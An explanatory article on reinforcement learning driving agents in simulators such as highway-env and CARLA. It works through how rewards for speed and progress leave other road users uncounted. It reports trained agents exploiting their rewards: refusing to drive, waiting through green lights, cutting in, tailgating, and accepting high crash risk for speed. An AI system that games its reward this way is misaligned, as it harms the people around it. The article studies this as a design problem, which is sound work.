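# How reinforcement learning driving agents rewarded for progress affect other road users

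## What does a learned driver maximise, and how is harm to others measured?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program takes an action, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Researchers have trained simulated cars this way for about a decade, usually with a score that rises with speed or distance covered and drops when the car crashes. Other road users affect that score mostly as obstacles. A car can therefore score well while it pulls into gaps that are too small, tailgates or makes the driver behind brake hard. A small body of research, nearly all in simulation, examines how often this happens and what prevents it.

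### One simulated drive

One example is the motorway task in highway-env, a small open-source simulator. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway*, the default task has four lanes, 50 other vehicles and a 40-second drive in which the agent makes one decision per second. The agent's car is called the ego vehicle, and the other 50 vehicles are the background traffic.

Each second, the agent receives an observation, here the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and its nearest neighbours. It then picks an action: move one lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. The simulator moves every vehicle forward and returns a reward, a single number that here rises with speed and falls with a collision. An episode lasts forty rounds unless a crash ends it early. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, and nowadays it is almost always a neural network.

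The agent does not maximise the next second's reward. It maximises the return, which adds up the rewards over the rest of the drive and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. A penalty that comes ten steps later counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its full value when γ = 0.9, and about 90% when γ = 0.99. So with a low γ, a manoeuvre that earns reward now can score well even if it causes trouble later. A crash reduces the agent's total reward both through the penalty and by ending the episode, so a crash at second 15 forfeits 25 seconds of driving rewards.

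At first the agent drives more or less at random. In Q-learning, one common method, a network estimates the return Q(s, a) that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step the method nudges that estimate towards what happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the update, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Other methods adjust the policy itself, making actions more likely if they led to better returns than expected. Two of these, PPO and SAC, dominate recent driving work, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The method affects how fast and how reliably an agent learns, but all of them train the agent to increase G, which contains only what the designer put into r.

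Li and colleagues add that most studies make the ego vehicle the only learner and treat surrounding vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals as part of the environment. A driver who brakes behind the ego vehicle is therefore formally part of the environment, just as a traffic light is. That braking counts in the agent's training only if it affects the ego vehicle's own rewards, for instance through a rear-end collision.

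### The simulators

The Farama Foundation's *HighwayEnv Documentation* lists scenes for merging, roundabouts, intersections and exits, as well as the motorway. Highway-env runs quickly because it leaves out most detail and represents cars as rectangles seen from above. CARLA simulates towns in 3D, with pedestrians, traffic lights and cameras, so an agent can learn from images, though far more slowly.

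SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), from the German Aerospace Center, models traffic across whole road networks and has a built-in tool for logging near-collisions. Flow connects SUMO to reinforcement learning software, and researchers mostly use it to study whether a few learned cars can improve the traffic around them. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) highlights two examples of this research, Wu and colleagues' experiments on stabilising traffic flow and a benchmark by Vinitsky and colleagues.

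### How the other cars drive

Any finding about effects on other drivers depends on how those drivers react, and in most of these simulators a formula does the reacting. The usual one is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) set out in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It gives a car's acceleration as

dv/dt = a·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (D/s)²], with D = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

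- v is the car's speed and v₀ the speed its driver would like to reach
- s is the gap to the leader, bumper to bumper, and Δv the closing speed
- a is the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate
- T is the desired time gap and s₀ the distance kept at a standstill
- D is the gap that the driver wants at this moment

The first part of the bracket brings the car towards its desired speed. The last term brakes it in proportion to the square of D/s. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) uses v₀ = 120 km/h, T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1.4 m/s² and b = 2.0 m/s² for a normal driver, and a time gap of T = 1.0 s for an aggressive one.

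Suppose such a normal driver is doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the ego vehicle moves in 30 m ahead at the same speed. The driver's desired gap is 2 + 45 = 47 m, and the formula gives braking of about 3 m/s², which is firm. If the ego vehicle instead moves in only 12 m ahead, at 24 m/s, the desired gap rises to about 101 m and the formula gives braking of 98 m/s², which is ten times the acceleration of gravity and more than any car can achieve. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* caps braking at 6 m/s².

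Treiber and colleagues deliberately built the model so that drivers overreact in an emergency, braking harder than strictly necessary, which keeps the model free of collisions. Because the simulated follower brakes this hard and has no reaction time, it avoids collisions with the ego vehicle that a real driver might not.

For lane changes, background traffic commonly follows MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". A car may change lane only if its new follower would not have to brake harder than a safe limit, about 4 m/s² in Kesting and colleagues' account. The change must also be worth making. Let E be the acceleration that the lane-changing car gains, N the change in acceleration for the new follower, and O the change for the old follower left behind. As the Farama Foundation's *Behavior* gives the rule, the car moves over if

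E + p·(N + O) ≥ a small threshold

The politeness factor p sets how much weight the driver gives to other people's braking. At p = 0 the driver ignores the effect on its neighbours, and at p = 1 it weighs their accelerations as much as its own. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) uses negative values to represent aggressiveness. Modellers typically choose a value between 0 and 0.5.

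In the earlier example of a lane change into a 30 m gap, the new follower goes from accelerating at 0.5 m/s² to braking at 3 m/s², so N is about −3.4. If the car changing lanes gains 1.0 m/s² and nobody is behind it in the old lane, the sum is 1.0 at p = 0, and the car changes lanes. At p = 0.5 the sum is −0.7, so the car stays in its lane.

In highway-env, background drivers have a default politeness of 0, so they give no weight to how a lane change affects others, except that they won't force another driver to brake harder than 2 m/s². The learned agent has no such limit because MOBIL doesn't check its lane changes, so it can make the 12 m cut-in that every background driver would reject.

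### Measuring what happens to other people

Counting collisions misses most of what matters here. Both lane changes above can end without contact, and the count is then zero, the same as if the ego vehicle had stayed in its lane. Traffic engineers also use measures computed from gaps and speeds. The table applies these to the follower, who is travelling at 30 m/s in both cases.

| Measure | Formula | Ego vehicle 30 m ahead, same speed | Ego vehicle 12 m ahead, 6 m/s slower |
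|---|---|---|---|
| Headway | gap ÷ follower's speed | 1.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Time to collision (TTC) | gap ÷ closing speed | none, the gap is not closing | 2.0 s |
| Deceleration needed to avoid a crash (DRAC) | closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) | 0 | 1.5 m/s² |
| DRAC after a 1 s reaction time | closing speed ÷ (2 × (TTC − 1 s)) | 0 | 3.0 m/s² |
| Braking by the simulated follower | IDM | 3.0 m/s² | 6.0 m/s², at highway-env's cut-off |

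The formulas for TTC and the two versions of DRAC come from SUMO's *SSM Device*, the manual page for its near-collision logger.

In the 30 m case, TTC and DRAC register nothing because neither vehicle is closing on the other, yet the follower brakes at 3 m/s². Only the headway reveals the problem. Kesting and colleagues give 1.4 s as the typical time gap in dense traffic and 1.8 s as the German authorities' recommendation, so 1.0 s is short. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, notes that some countries fine drivers based on headway. The same formula applied to the ego vehicle and its leader measures tailgating.

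DRAC is the braking the follower needs to avoid a collision, which may be quite different from how hard it actually brakes. The best estimate of the braking the ego vehicle forced is probably the difference between the follower's actual braking and what it would have been without the manoeuvre, which is MOBIL's N. SUMO records the brake rate of the vehicle carrying the logging device and that vehicle's headway to its own leader, so a researcher who equips only the ego vehicle has no direct measurement of the follower's braking.

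Where paths cross, engineers use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the next one entering it. If the ego vehicle leaves a spot in a junction at 10.0 s and another car enters it at 10.7 s, the value is 0.7 s. SUMO's logger covers only vehicles, so near-misses with pedestrians need separate code.

**Conflicts.** The US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2009) defines a conflict, or near-miss, as an encounter in which two road users will probably collide unless one takes evasive action. Its example is a car that cuts in abruptly on its way to a turning lane. Software identifies conflicts using numerical thresholds. SUMO logs a conflict by default when TTC falls below 3.0 s or DRAC exceeds 3.0 m/s², whereas the conflict map in FHWA's software uses a TTC limit of 1.5 s. The 12 m cut-in,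 with its TTC of 2.0 s, is therefore a conflict under SUMO's default TTC limit but not under FHWA's. It also stays within both of SUMO's deceleration limits (3.4 m/s² for the version with a reaction time). A conflict rate is the count divided by distance or time, so 6 conflicts in 200 km make 3 per 100 km. Two studies' rates are comparable only if they used the same thresholds.

A count also doesn't measure how long the danger lasted. Two encounters can have the same minimum TTC of 2 s, even if TTC stays below the limit for half a second in one and ten seconds in the other. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* therefore includes a measure of the total time TTC spends below a chosen limit.

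Conflicts predict crashes, but not very well. FHWA compared simulated conflicts at 83 signalised urban intersections with insurance records and found roughly 20,000 conflicts for every crash, though the ratio varied by type of conflict. Conflict counts explained 41% of the variation in crashes between sites, compared with 68% for models based on traffic volume. The simulations modelled ordinary drivers, not learned agents, so the conflict-to-crash ratio shouldn't be used to estimate crashes from a learned agent's conflicts. A conflict is better treated as an imposition in itself, because someone had to react.

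**Delay** is the extra time a trip takes compared with an undisturbed one. A following driver who covers 600 m at 24 m/s instead of 30 m/s takes 25 s instead of 20 s, a delay of 5 s. Ten drivers held up equally lose 50 s in total.

Most of the delay a driver causes may fall on people far behind. In Kesting and colleagues' simulation of dense traffic on a ring road, a single lane change makes one driver brake, the next driver brakes a little more, and cars further back come to a standstill. On German motorways, such stop-and-go waves move backwards at about 15 km/h and can travel more than 10 km. At that speed, a wave travels only about 170 m in a 40-second episode, so a short simulated drive ends before most of the delay has occurred.

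**Comfort.** Many driving rewards include a comfort term, often a penalty on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Jerk, as *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* defines it, takes one road user as input, whereas TTC and DRAC take two, so a good comfort score doesn't show that the driving is considerate. In the 12 m cut-in, the ego vehicle can hold a steady 24 m/s, with no forward jerk and only a mild sideways sway. The follower goes from steady driving to braking at 6 m/s², and if that takes half a second, the jerk is 12 m/s³. The follower's passengers feel that jolt, but a penalty on the ego vehicle's jerk doesn't include it.

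## What did driving rewards count, and what did they leave out?

The reward for most highway-env scenes fits on one line. Farama's *Rewards* gives it as

R = a·(v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b·collision

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, v_min and v_max are the ends of its speed range, a and b are weights, and "collision" is 1 if the ego vehicle has crashed and 0 otherwise. The speed part is a progress term, meaning a term that grows with speed or distance along the route.

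In Farama's code for the motorway task, the reward for speed is zero at 20 m/s or below and 0.4 at 30 m/s. Driving in the rightmost lane adds 0.1, a crash subtracts 1, and changing lanes has no penalty. The code then rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1.

If the 12 m cut-in at 24 m/s described earlier happens in the rightmost lane, the ego vehicle receives a reward of 0.84 for that second, the same as it would with no vehicle behind it.

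After rescaling, the crash penalty subtracts about 0.67 from the reward. Even a slow car in the leftmost lane earns 0.67 per second, so a crash with 25 seconds left forfeits future reward of at least 25 times the penalty, before discounting.

The developers deliberately left safe distances out of the reward. They wanted to keep it as simple as possible and have the agent learn sensible driving through training. They argue that the agent will keep its distance anyway because the vehicle ahead could brake at any time. Even if they are right, that risk gives the agent no reason to leave room for the vehicle behind.

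### CARLA in 2017

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, introduced the simulator and trained an agent to reach destinations in a small town with cars and pedestrians. The reward at each step was

r = 1000·Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

- Δd is the distance gained towards the goal in kilometres, so each metre earns 1 point
- Δv is the change in speed in km/h
- Δc is the added collision damage
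- Δs and Δo are the changes in the share of the car that overlaps the sidewalk and the opposite lane

In training, a collision also ended the episode.

The weight on collision damage is tiny. If damage runs from 0 to 1, a total wreck loses the agent 0.00002 points. If damage is an impulse in newton-seconds, a 1,500 kg car that crashes to a stop from 36 km/h registers 15,000 and loses 0.3 points, less than it earns for one metre of progress. *SECANT* (2021) used impulse in a later CARLA reward, with a weight five times as large, so the same crash would cancel the reward for 1.5 m of progress.

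The sidewalk term is also odd because it depends on the change in the car's overlap with the sidewalk. A car that drives fully onto the sidewalk loses 2 points, then gets them back when it leaves. Apart from discounting, a car that drives 100 m along the sidewalk and then leaves it has no net sidewalk penalty and earns 100 points for progress, provided it hits nothing.

Pedestrians otherwise affect the reward only through collision damage, a single term that also covers cars and lamp posts. In the town and weather it was trained in, the agent hit a pedestrian about once every 17.8 km and another car once every 0.58 km. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggested that a large penalty for hitting pedestrians could explain why those collisions were so rare, but their formula has no separate pedestrian penalty. CARLA's pedestrians also try to avoid vehicles, so the agent may have hit fewer of them partly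 because they got out of the way. The reward doesn't change when a pedestrian gets out of the way or a car behind the agent brakes hard.

### Two rewards from 2025

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, built their reward around a single source of points, the percentage of the route that the car completes in each step:

r = RC·(p₁·p₂·p₃ …) − T

RC is that percentage. Each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, where 1 means no penalty. The speeding factor, for example, falls gradually to 0 as the car reaches 8 km/h over the limit. The car earns nothing while it is on the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane. Collisions and red-light violations end the episode and subtract T = 1 from the reward. Several other failures, such as leaving the road, end the episode without this subtraction.

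CaRL does count some near-misses. At each step the software projects every vehicle and pedestrian forward for one second at constant speed. If the ego vehicle would touch any of them, the software halves its reward for the next 500 simulator steps, which is 50 seconds at the training rate. This can apply to a vehicle behind as well as one ahead. But one second is too short to catch the 12 m cut-in. The gap closes at 6 m/s, so 6 m remain after one second, and the ego vehicle keeps its full reward even though the follower has to brake hard.

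The reward also has a comfort factor, with six limits on the ego vehicle's own acceleration, jerk and turning. Breaking all six halves the reward.

V-Max is a training framework that replays recorded real-world traffic around the ego vehicle. Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), in *V-Max*, compared three rewards, each of which adds to the one before:

- Safety: −1 for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light
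- Navigation: also +0.2 for progress and −0.6 for leaving the route
- Behaviour: also +0.5 for comfortable driving, up to 0.3 for speed, and −0.6 for exceeding the speed limit

The paper describes the behaviour reward as encouraging a safe distance to other vehicles, but the printed formula has no distance term. So near-misses and braking by the vehicle behind are not counted, and pedestrians count only if the agent's car hits them. The formula also takes the larger of 1 and the ratio of speed to speed limit, which would give a stationary car the full 0.3, so presumably the smaller was intended.

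Recorded cars can't brake for the ego vehicle, so a bad cut-in in the replayed traffic may end in a rear-end collision, which subtracts a point and ends the episode. The reward therefore takes some account of the following car, though not by design. In highway-env, the following car usually brakes hard enough to prevent the collision, so the ego vehicle avoids the penalty.

| Reward | Follower | Pedestrians | Near-misses |
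|---|---|---|---|
| highway-env motorway | Only in a collision | None in the scene | Not counted |
| CARLA 2017 | Only in a collision | In a collision, and loosely through the sidewalk term | Not counted |
| CaRL | In a collision, or if contact is less than 1 s away | As for the follower | Counted within 1 s |
| V-Max, behaviour reward | Only in a collision | Only in a collision | Not counted |

### Why designers keep rewards simple

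Adding penalties to a reward can make an agent worse. The most common failure is an agent that won't drive, because a parked car avoids penalties for speeding, jolting its passengers or running into anyone. Jaeger and colleagues point to an earlier reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. If other traffic can steer or brake around the car, the best policy under that reward is never to move.

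Adding a progress term doesn't always solve this. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an older CARLA agent whose reward adds up scores for speed, position and heading. Roach gets the full speed score for standing still at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time, so some agents learned to wait through the green for the next red. When the researchers quadrupled the number of driving samples used for each update, the agent learned not to drive at all on many routes, since standing still already scored well for position and heading.

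CaRL multiplies progress by its penalties so that a stationary car earns zero, however well it does on time to collision, comfort and speed-limit compliance. If those terms each added points instead, the car would collect all of them without moving. Jaeger and colleagues tried the additive version. It worked in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives where the car starts at the speed of the human driver it replaces, but preliminary experiments in CARLA went worse because agents got stuck not driving.

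Farama forbids negative rewards in highway-env because an agent that expects to lose points for the rest of the drive may score higher by crashing. For example, suppose an agent loses 1 point per second while waiting at a blocked junction and 10 points for a crash, which ends the drive. With 20 seconds left, it would lose 20 points by waiting but only 10 by crashing.

Simple rewards can also produce aggressive driving. NuPlan scenes last 15 seconds, and an agent that finishes its route early can earn no more reward, so it loses nothing by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues found that their agents drove aggressively for short-term progress and focused less on avoiding collisions. They fixed this by adding a survival bonus at every step, which made up 60 of the 100 points available in a scene. As in highway-env, the agent avoided crashing mainly because it would lose the remaining reward, but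 a near-miss does not reduce the reward unless the designer adds a term for it.

### Adding up the rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough criticism of these rewards. The researchers reviewed 19 papers, including every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at the top robotics and machine learning venues. They studied 10 closely, usually writing to the papers' authors for missing details, and proposed eight checks for reward functions. A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

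1. Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for a style of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, instead of for results.
2. Wrong preferences: a drive that people agree is worse gets the higher total.
3. Wrong risk tolerance: driving gets a higher total than staying parked even at a crash rate that people would not accept.
4. Loopholes: trained agents misbehave in a way that earns reward.
5. Missing attributes: the reward leaves out an outcome that matters.
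6. Redundant attributes: two terms measure the same outcome.
7. Trial-and-error design: the designers adjust the reward until the agent performs well.
8. Incomplete description: the paper omits the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode.

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping. Some shaping terms concerned other vehicles, with one paper rewarding greater distance from them and another penalising getting close. Other terms could encourage driving that is worse for the people nearby. One penalised having the turn signal on, which is how other drivers know that a car is about to move over. Another reward added 0.5 for each overtake and subtracted 0.25 for a lane change, so an overtake with one lane change gave a net reward of 0.25, however it affected the driver being passed.

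For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway along its route with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crashing car the higher total.

The 2017 CARLA reward is one of the seven. On a 1 km route, the crashing car earns 500 points for distance and 3 for reaching 60 km/h, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the crash. It totals about 501 points, while the parked car gets 0. Knox and colleagues ignored discounting, which nearly all of the papers used in training. Including it would not change the order here, because the car earns its progress points before the crash, so its discounted total is still above zero.

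The remaining two rewards put the parked car ahead of the crash, and the third check asks by how much. It looks for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

One of the two comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing junctions. It gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. By Knox and colleagues' estimates, a successful crossing totals 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting out the 20-second limit −1. So

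p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.83

An agent would therefore earn more reward by driving than by waiting if it crossed safely slightly more than five times for each crash. A crossing is about 20 m long, so this is one collision every 0.11 km.

Under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving and staying parked score equally when the agent crashes once per 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest reward, an agent that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

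The comparison is rough because one of the nine papers is about a racing game, and a busy junction is more dangerous per metre than an ordinary road, though probably not thousands of times more. The result also doesn't mean that the trained agents crashed this often. Under the 2017 CARLA reward, a completed drive earns 1,003 points, about twice as much as one that ends in a crash halfway, so an agent that can avoid crashing earns more by doing so. The arithmetic matters when an agent can't drive safely and must choose between a risky drive and not driving.

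Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low, because an agent that is penalized heavily early in training, while it still crashes constantly, learns to stay put. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

They saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, such as those that let agents elsewhere circle forever to collect the same points. They think this may be because designers refine rewards by trial and error. All eight author groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by hand until the agent drove acceptably, and a designer who sees a car going in circles will fix the reward. Trial and error is probably much worse at catching harm to others, because a designer watching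 the agent's car may never look at the car braking behind it.

Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions, so a reader couldn't have done these calculations for the other nine from the paper alone.

### Later rewards

Knox and colleagues' sample ends around 2020. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) covers some of the same papers and several newer ones, and sorts their reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules.

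**Safety.** The simplest and most common safety term is a fixed penalty for a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues object that it scores a drive full of near-collisions the same as a careful one. Many versions also give the same penalty for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Among the papers that improve on this, one scales the penalty with the square of the ego vehicle's speed, a few give larger penalties for hitting certain kinds of road user, and others penalise near-collisions, short distances or a low time to collision.

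Most papers use a reward for progress, measured as speed, distance covered or closeness to a target speed. Three also include a reward for overtaking. The target speed is often the speed limit, whatever the traffic or weather.

**Comfort.** Nine of the papers have no comfort term at all. The rest mostly penalise the ego vehicle's own acceleration, jerk or steering.

Most of the traffic rules in these rewards concern lane-keeping and speed limits. Only one paper rewards respecting right of way and only one penalises following too closely, although these are two of the rules that most directly protect other drivers.

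Most of the papers add their reward terms together, which sets no priority between them. Abouelazm and colleagues repeat an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road. If the agent loses points for every second of waiting, the total waiting penalty can eventually exceed the collision penalty, so the agent scores better by driving into the obstacle.

None of the four categories covers delay to other people. A reward with a well-designed term in each category could still give the ego vehicle a full score while it held up a queue of traffic.

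### Omission as indifference

Knox and colleagues check for missing attributes because, as Amodei and colleagues point out in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a designer who leaves an outcome out of the reward in effect declares indifference to it. Knox and colleagues give the example of passenger comfort. If the reward counts progress but not the passengers' experience, the agent may accelerate and brake harshly, because the reward doesn't penalize it for doing so.

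The same reasoning applies outside the car. Knox and colleagues say a driving reward should consider the people there, including people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists and the public body that builds and maintains the roads, as well as pollution and the climate. Most of the rewards above include these people only as things the ego vehicle might hit.

If a reward gave even a small weight to N, the new follower's change in acceleration in MOBIL, hard enough braking by the follower would outweigh a small gain in speed. With a weight of zero, no amount of braking does. In highway-env, going 0.1 m/s faster is worth 0.004 points per second before rescaling. If everything else in the ego vehicle's future is equal, the agent earns more by going 0.1 m/s faster, however hard the car behind has to brake.

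An agent that is indifferent to other road users gains nothing from making them brake. If two gaps in traffic are equally good for the agent, its reward gives it no reason to choose the one that inconveniences someone else. How much harm it does depends on how often the faster option for the agent is also the worse one for the road users around it.

In arguing for simple rewards, Farama, Jaeger and colleagues, and Knox and colleagues all want designers to reward results and leave the agent to work out how to achieve them. Counting the effect on the driver behind would be consistent with that principle. If that driver has to brake at 6 m/s², the braking is a result of the manoeuvre, just as a jolt to the agent's passenger is. A bonus for keeping 30 m from the next car is suspect by the same principle, because distance is only a means to safety.

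Deciding how much weight to give effects on other road users is harder. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, including harm to people outside the car. They note that the US Department of Transportation already values a statistical life at $11.6 million (its 2020 figure) when it weighs small risks of death against costs. They cite no official price for a driver's hard braking or ten seconds of delay, so a designer would have to estimate what people would pay to avoid it.

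## Why would a reward for speed produce cutting in and tailgating?

Suppose the ego vehicle is on highway-env's motorway, stuck behind a slow lorry at about 22 m/s. The next lane is clear ahead, but a car is approaching from behind in that lane at 33 m/s. If the ego vehicle pulls out now, it will be doing 25 m/s, 12 m in front of that car.

The gap closes at 8 m/s, so the time to collision is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 s. A follower who reacts at once can avoid a crash by braking at 8² ÷ (2 × 12) = 2.7 m/s² or more. A person who needs a second to react uses 8 of the 12 metres before touching the brake, and must then brake at 8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 8 m/s², which is close to the limit for a car on a dry road.

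In highway-env this follower would brake at once at the simulator's cap of 6 m/s² and match the ego vehicle's speed after 1.3 seconds, with almost 7 m to spare. A person who braked equally hard, but a second later, would hit the ego vehicle at a closing speed of 4 m/s. (The example takes one liberty. In the Farama Foundation's code, background drivers aim for no more than the lane's speed limit, which is 30 m/s here, so this follower is faster than the default ones.)

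When the ego vehicle pulls out, the speed part of its reward rises from 0.08 to 0.20 points per second, whether the car behind brakes at 2.7 m/s², brakes at 8 m/s², or isn't there.

The ego vehicle gains very little by pulling out at once. The follower would be past in about three seconds, leaving the lane free. Pulling out immediately lets the ego vehicle drive those three seconds at 25 m/s instead of 22 m/s, which puts it 9 m further down the road. A considerate driver would give up the 9 m, but the agent has a reason to wait only if pulling out might lower its reward, and here only a crash does that.

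### How much crash risk is a cut-in worth?

Knox and colleagues' comparison of driving with staying parked also works for a single manoeuvre. Assume that ten one-second steps remain, that there is no discounting, and that a crash, if it comes, comes immediately. Leave out the small bonus for driving on the right. With the weights in Farama's code, the totals are

- staying behind the lorry: 10 × 0.08 = 0.8
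- a successful cut-in: 10 × 0.20 = 2.0
- a crash: −1, and nothing afterwards

If p is the probability of a crash, cutting in has the higher expected total when

(1 − p)·2.0 − p·1 > 0.8

which holds for any p below 0.40. The agent does better by cutting in even if it crashes on almost four attempts in ten.

That result uses the raw reward. By default, the code then rescales each step's reward to (r + 1) ÷ 1.5, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The reward becomes 0.72 for a step behind the lorry, 0.80 for a step in the faster lane and 0 for a crash. The totals become 7.2, 8.0 and 0, so cutting in has the higher expected total only if p is below 0.10.

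Dividing every reward by 1.5 can't change the agent's choice, because it shrinks every total by the same proportion. Adding 1 to the reward at every step can change the choice if drives differ in length. If all drives lasted ten steps, each total would rise by 10 and their order would stay the same. But a crash ends the drive, so the agent gets the extra point only for each step it survives, and a car that crashes at once misses nearly all of those points.

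Shifting rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged only when the agent's actions can't affect how long the episode lasts. Farama's documentation omits this condition, but its ban on negative rewards depends on cases where actions do affect episode length.

The table gives the highest crash risk at which the cut-in still pays.

| Steps left | Crash −1, raw | Crash −1, rescaled | Crash −10, raw | Crash −10, rescaled |
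|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 30% | 10% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 51% | 10% | 23% | 1.2% |

With the raw reward, the agent tolerates more risk when more of the drive remains, because the gain from speed is larger but the penalty is the same. The rescaled reward also gives the agent more to lose when more of the drive remains, which cancels out the larger gain from speed.

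The columns for a penalty of −10 follow *SMARLA* (2023), a study of safety monitoring for trained agents. *SMARLA* used that penalty on a three-lane version of the motorway with 30-step episodes. It also rescaled the reward to between 0 and 1, and the last column assumes it used highway-env's formula to do this.

The 10% figure depends on the assumptions. If the ego vehicle has to move one lane to the left, it loses 0.033 points of its right-lane bonus per step, and the figure drops to 7%. If the new lane lets it reach 30 m/s, the figure rises to 23%. The fairest comparison is probably with waiting three seconds for the follower to pass and then pulling out, which lowers the figure to 3%, still one crash for every 33 cut-ins.

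In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that made this kind of trade. They rebuilt the motorway task in faster software, with the same reward weights, and slowed down the learning so that they could watch it. During the first million steps the agent learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps it had reached 0.85. After that the agent learned to speed up and began to crash more often. Rachum and colleagues explain that the extra speed added more reward than the extra crashes took away. This is a single run, and they didn't measure what happened to the cars behind, but it shows that more training can make an agent less careful.

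The agent may be unable to detect a car behind it. In the Farama Foundation's code, the setting that lets the agent observe vehicles behind it is off by default, and Rachum and colleagues' agent observes only itself and the four closest vehicles ahead. Such an agent can learn only the average risk of pulling out. Suppose a fast car is coming up behind on one occasion in ten, and half of the cut-ins in front of it end in a crash. The average risk is 5%, which is below the 10% threshold for pulling out, so the agent pulls out every time, even when a fast car is coming and the risk is 50%.

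Letting the agent see behind would solve that problem, and a larger crash penalty would make it more careful about real dangers. Neither change helps a follower who always brakes in time. The probability of a crash, p, is then zero, so the expected penalty is zero however large the crash penalty is, and the agent cuts in to gain 9 m.

### Tailgating

Tailgating differs from cutting in because a short gap ahead also endangers the ego vehicle. Behind a leader driving at 25 m/s, the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s whether the gap is 10 m or 40 m, so the shorter gap earns no extra reward per second.

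The ego vehicle earns the extra reward only once, while it is closing the gap. Closing a 30 m gap at 30 m/s behind a leader travelling at 25 m/s takes six seconds and earns an extra 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 points, or 0.8 after rescaling. Dropping back loses about the same amount, so an agent that is already close has a reason to stay there. Being close may also help it pass the leader sooner when another lane opens up.

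If 20 seconds remain after the agent has closed up on the car ahead, it can lose up to 20 × 0.8 = 16 points by crashing. Closing up therefore increases its expected reward if doing so raises the chance of a crash during the rest of the drive by less than 0.8 ÷ 16 = 5 percentage points.

As Farama argues, the agent has a reason to keep its distance because the car ahead could brake at any time. But how much distance it keeps depends on how often cars ahead brake hard in training and how heavily a crash is penalized. If hard braking is rare enough, the agent gets its best average score by following dangerously close.

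*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. The agent had to follow an erratic lead car for 30 seconds, as closely as possible without a collision, and it saw the car's movements 0.7 seconds late. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car made a randomly chosen manoeuvre, with a 0.002 probability of an emergency stop. Over the 20 manoeuvres in each drive, that comes to an emergency stop in about one drive in 25.

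An agent trained to maximise its average return still had occasional accidents, so uncertainty about the leader was not enough to make it safe. Greenberg and colleagues trained another agent with a method that concentrates on the worst 1% of drives. It kept a longer gap, used the accelerator and brake less, and had no accidents. However, the reward in this game explicitly favoured staying close, which makes it a harsher test than a reward for speed alone.

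The cars an agent follows in highway-env are much less erratic than human drivers. They follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), so they brake only in response to the traffic ahead, never because a driver is distracted or sees an animal near the road. An agent trained among them therefore has less reason to keep its distance than one on a real road would.

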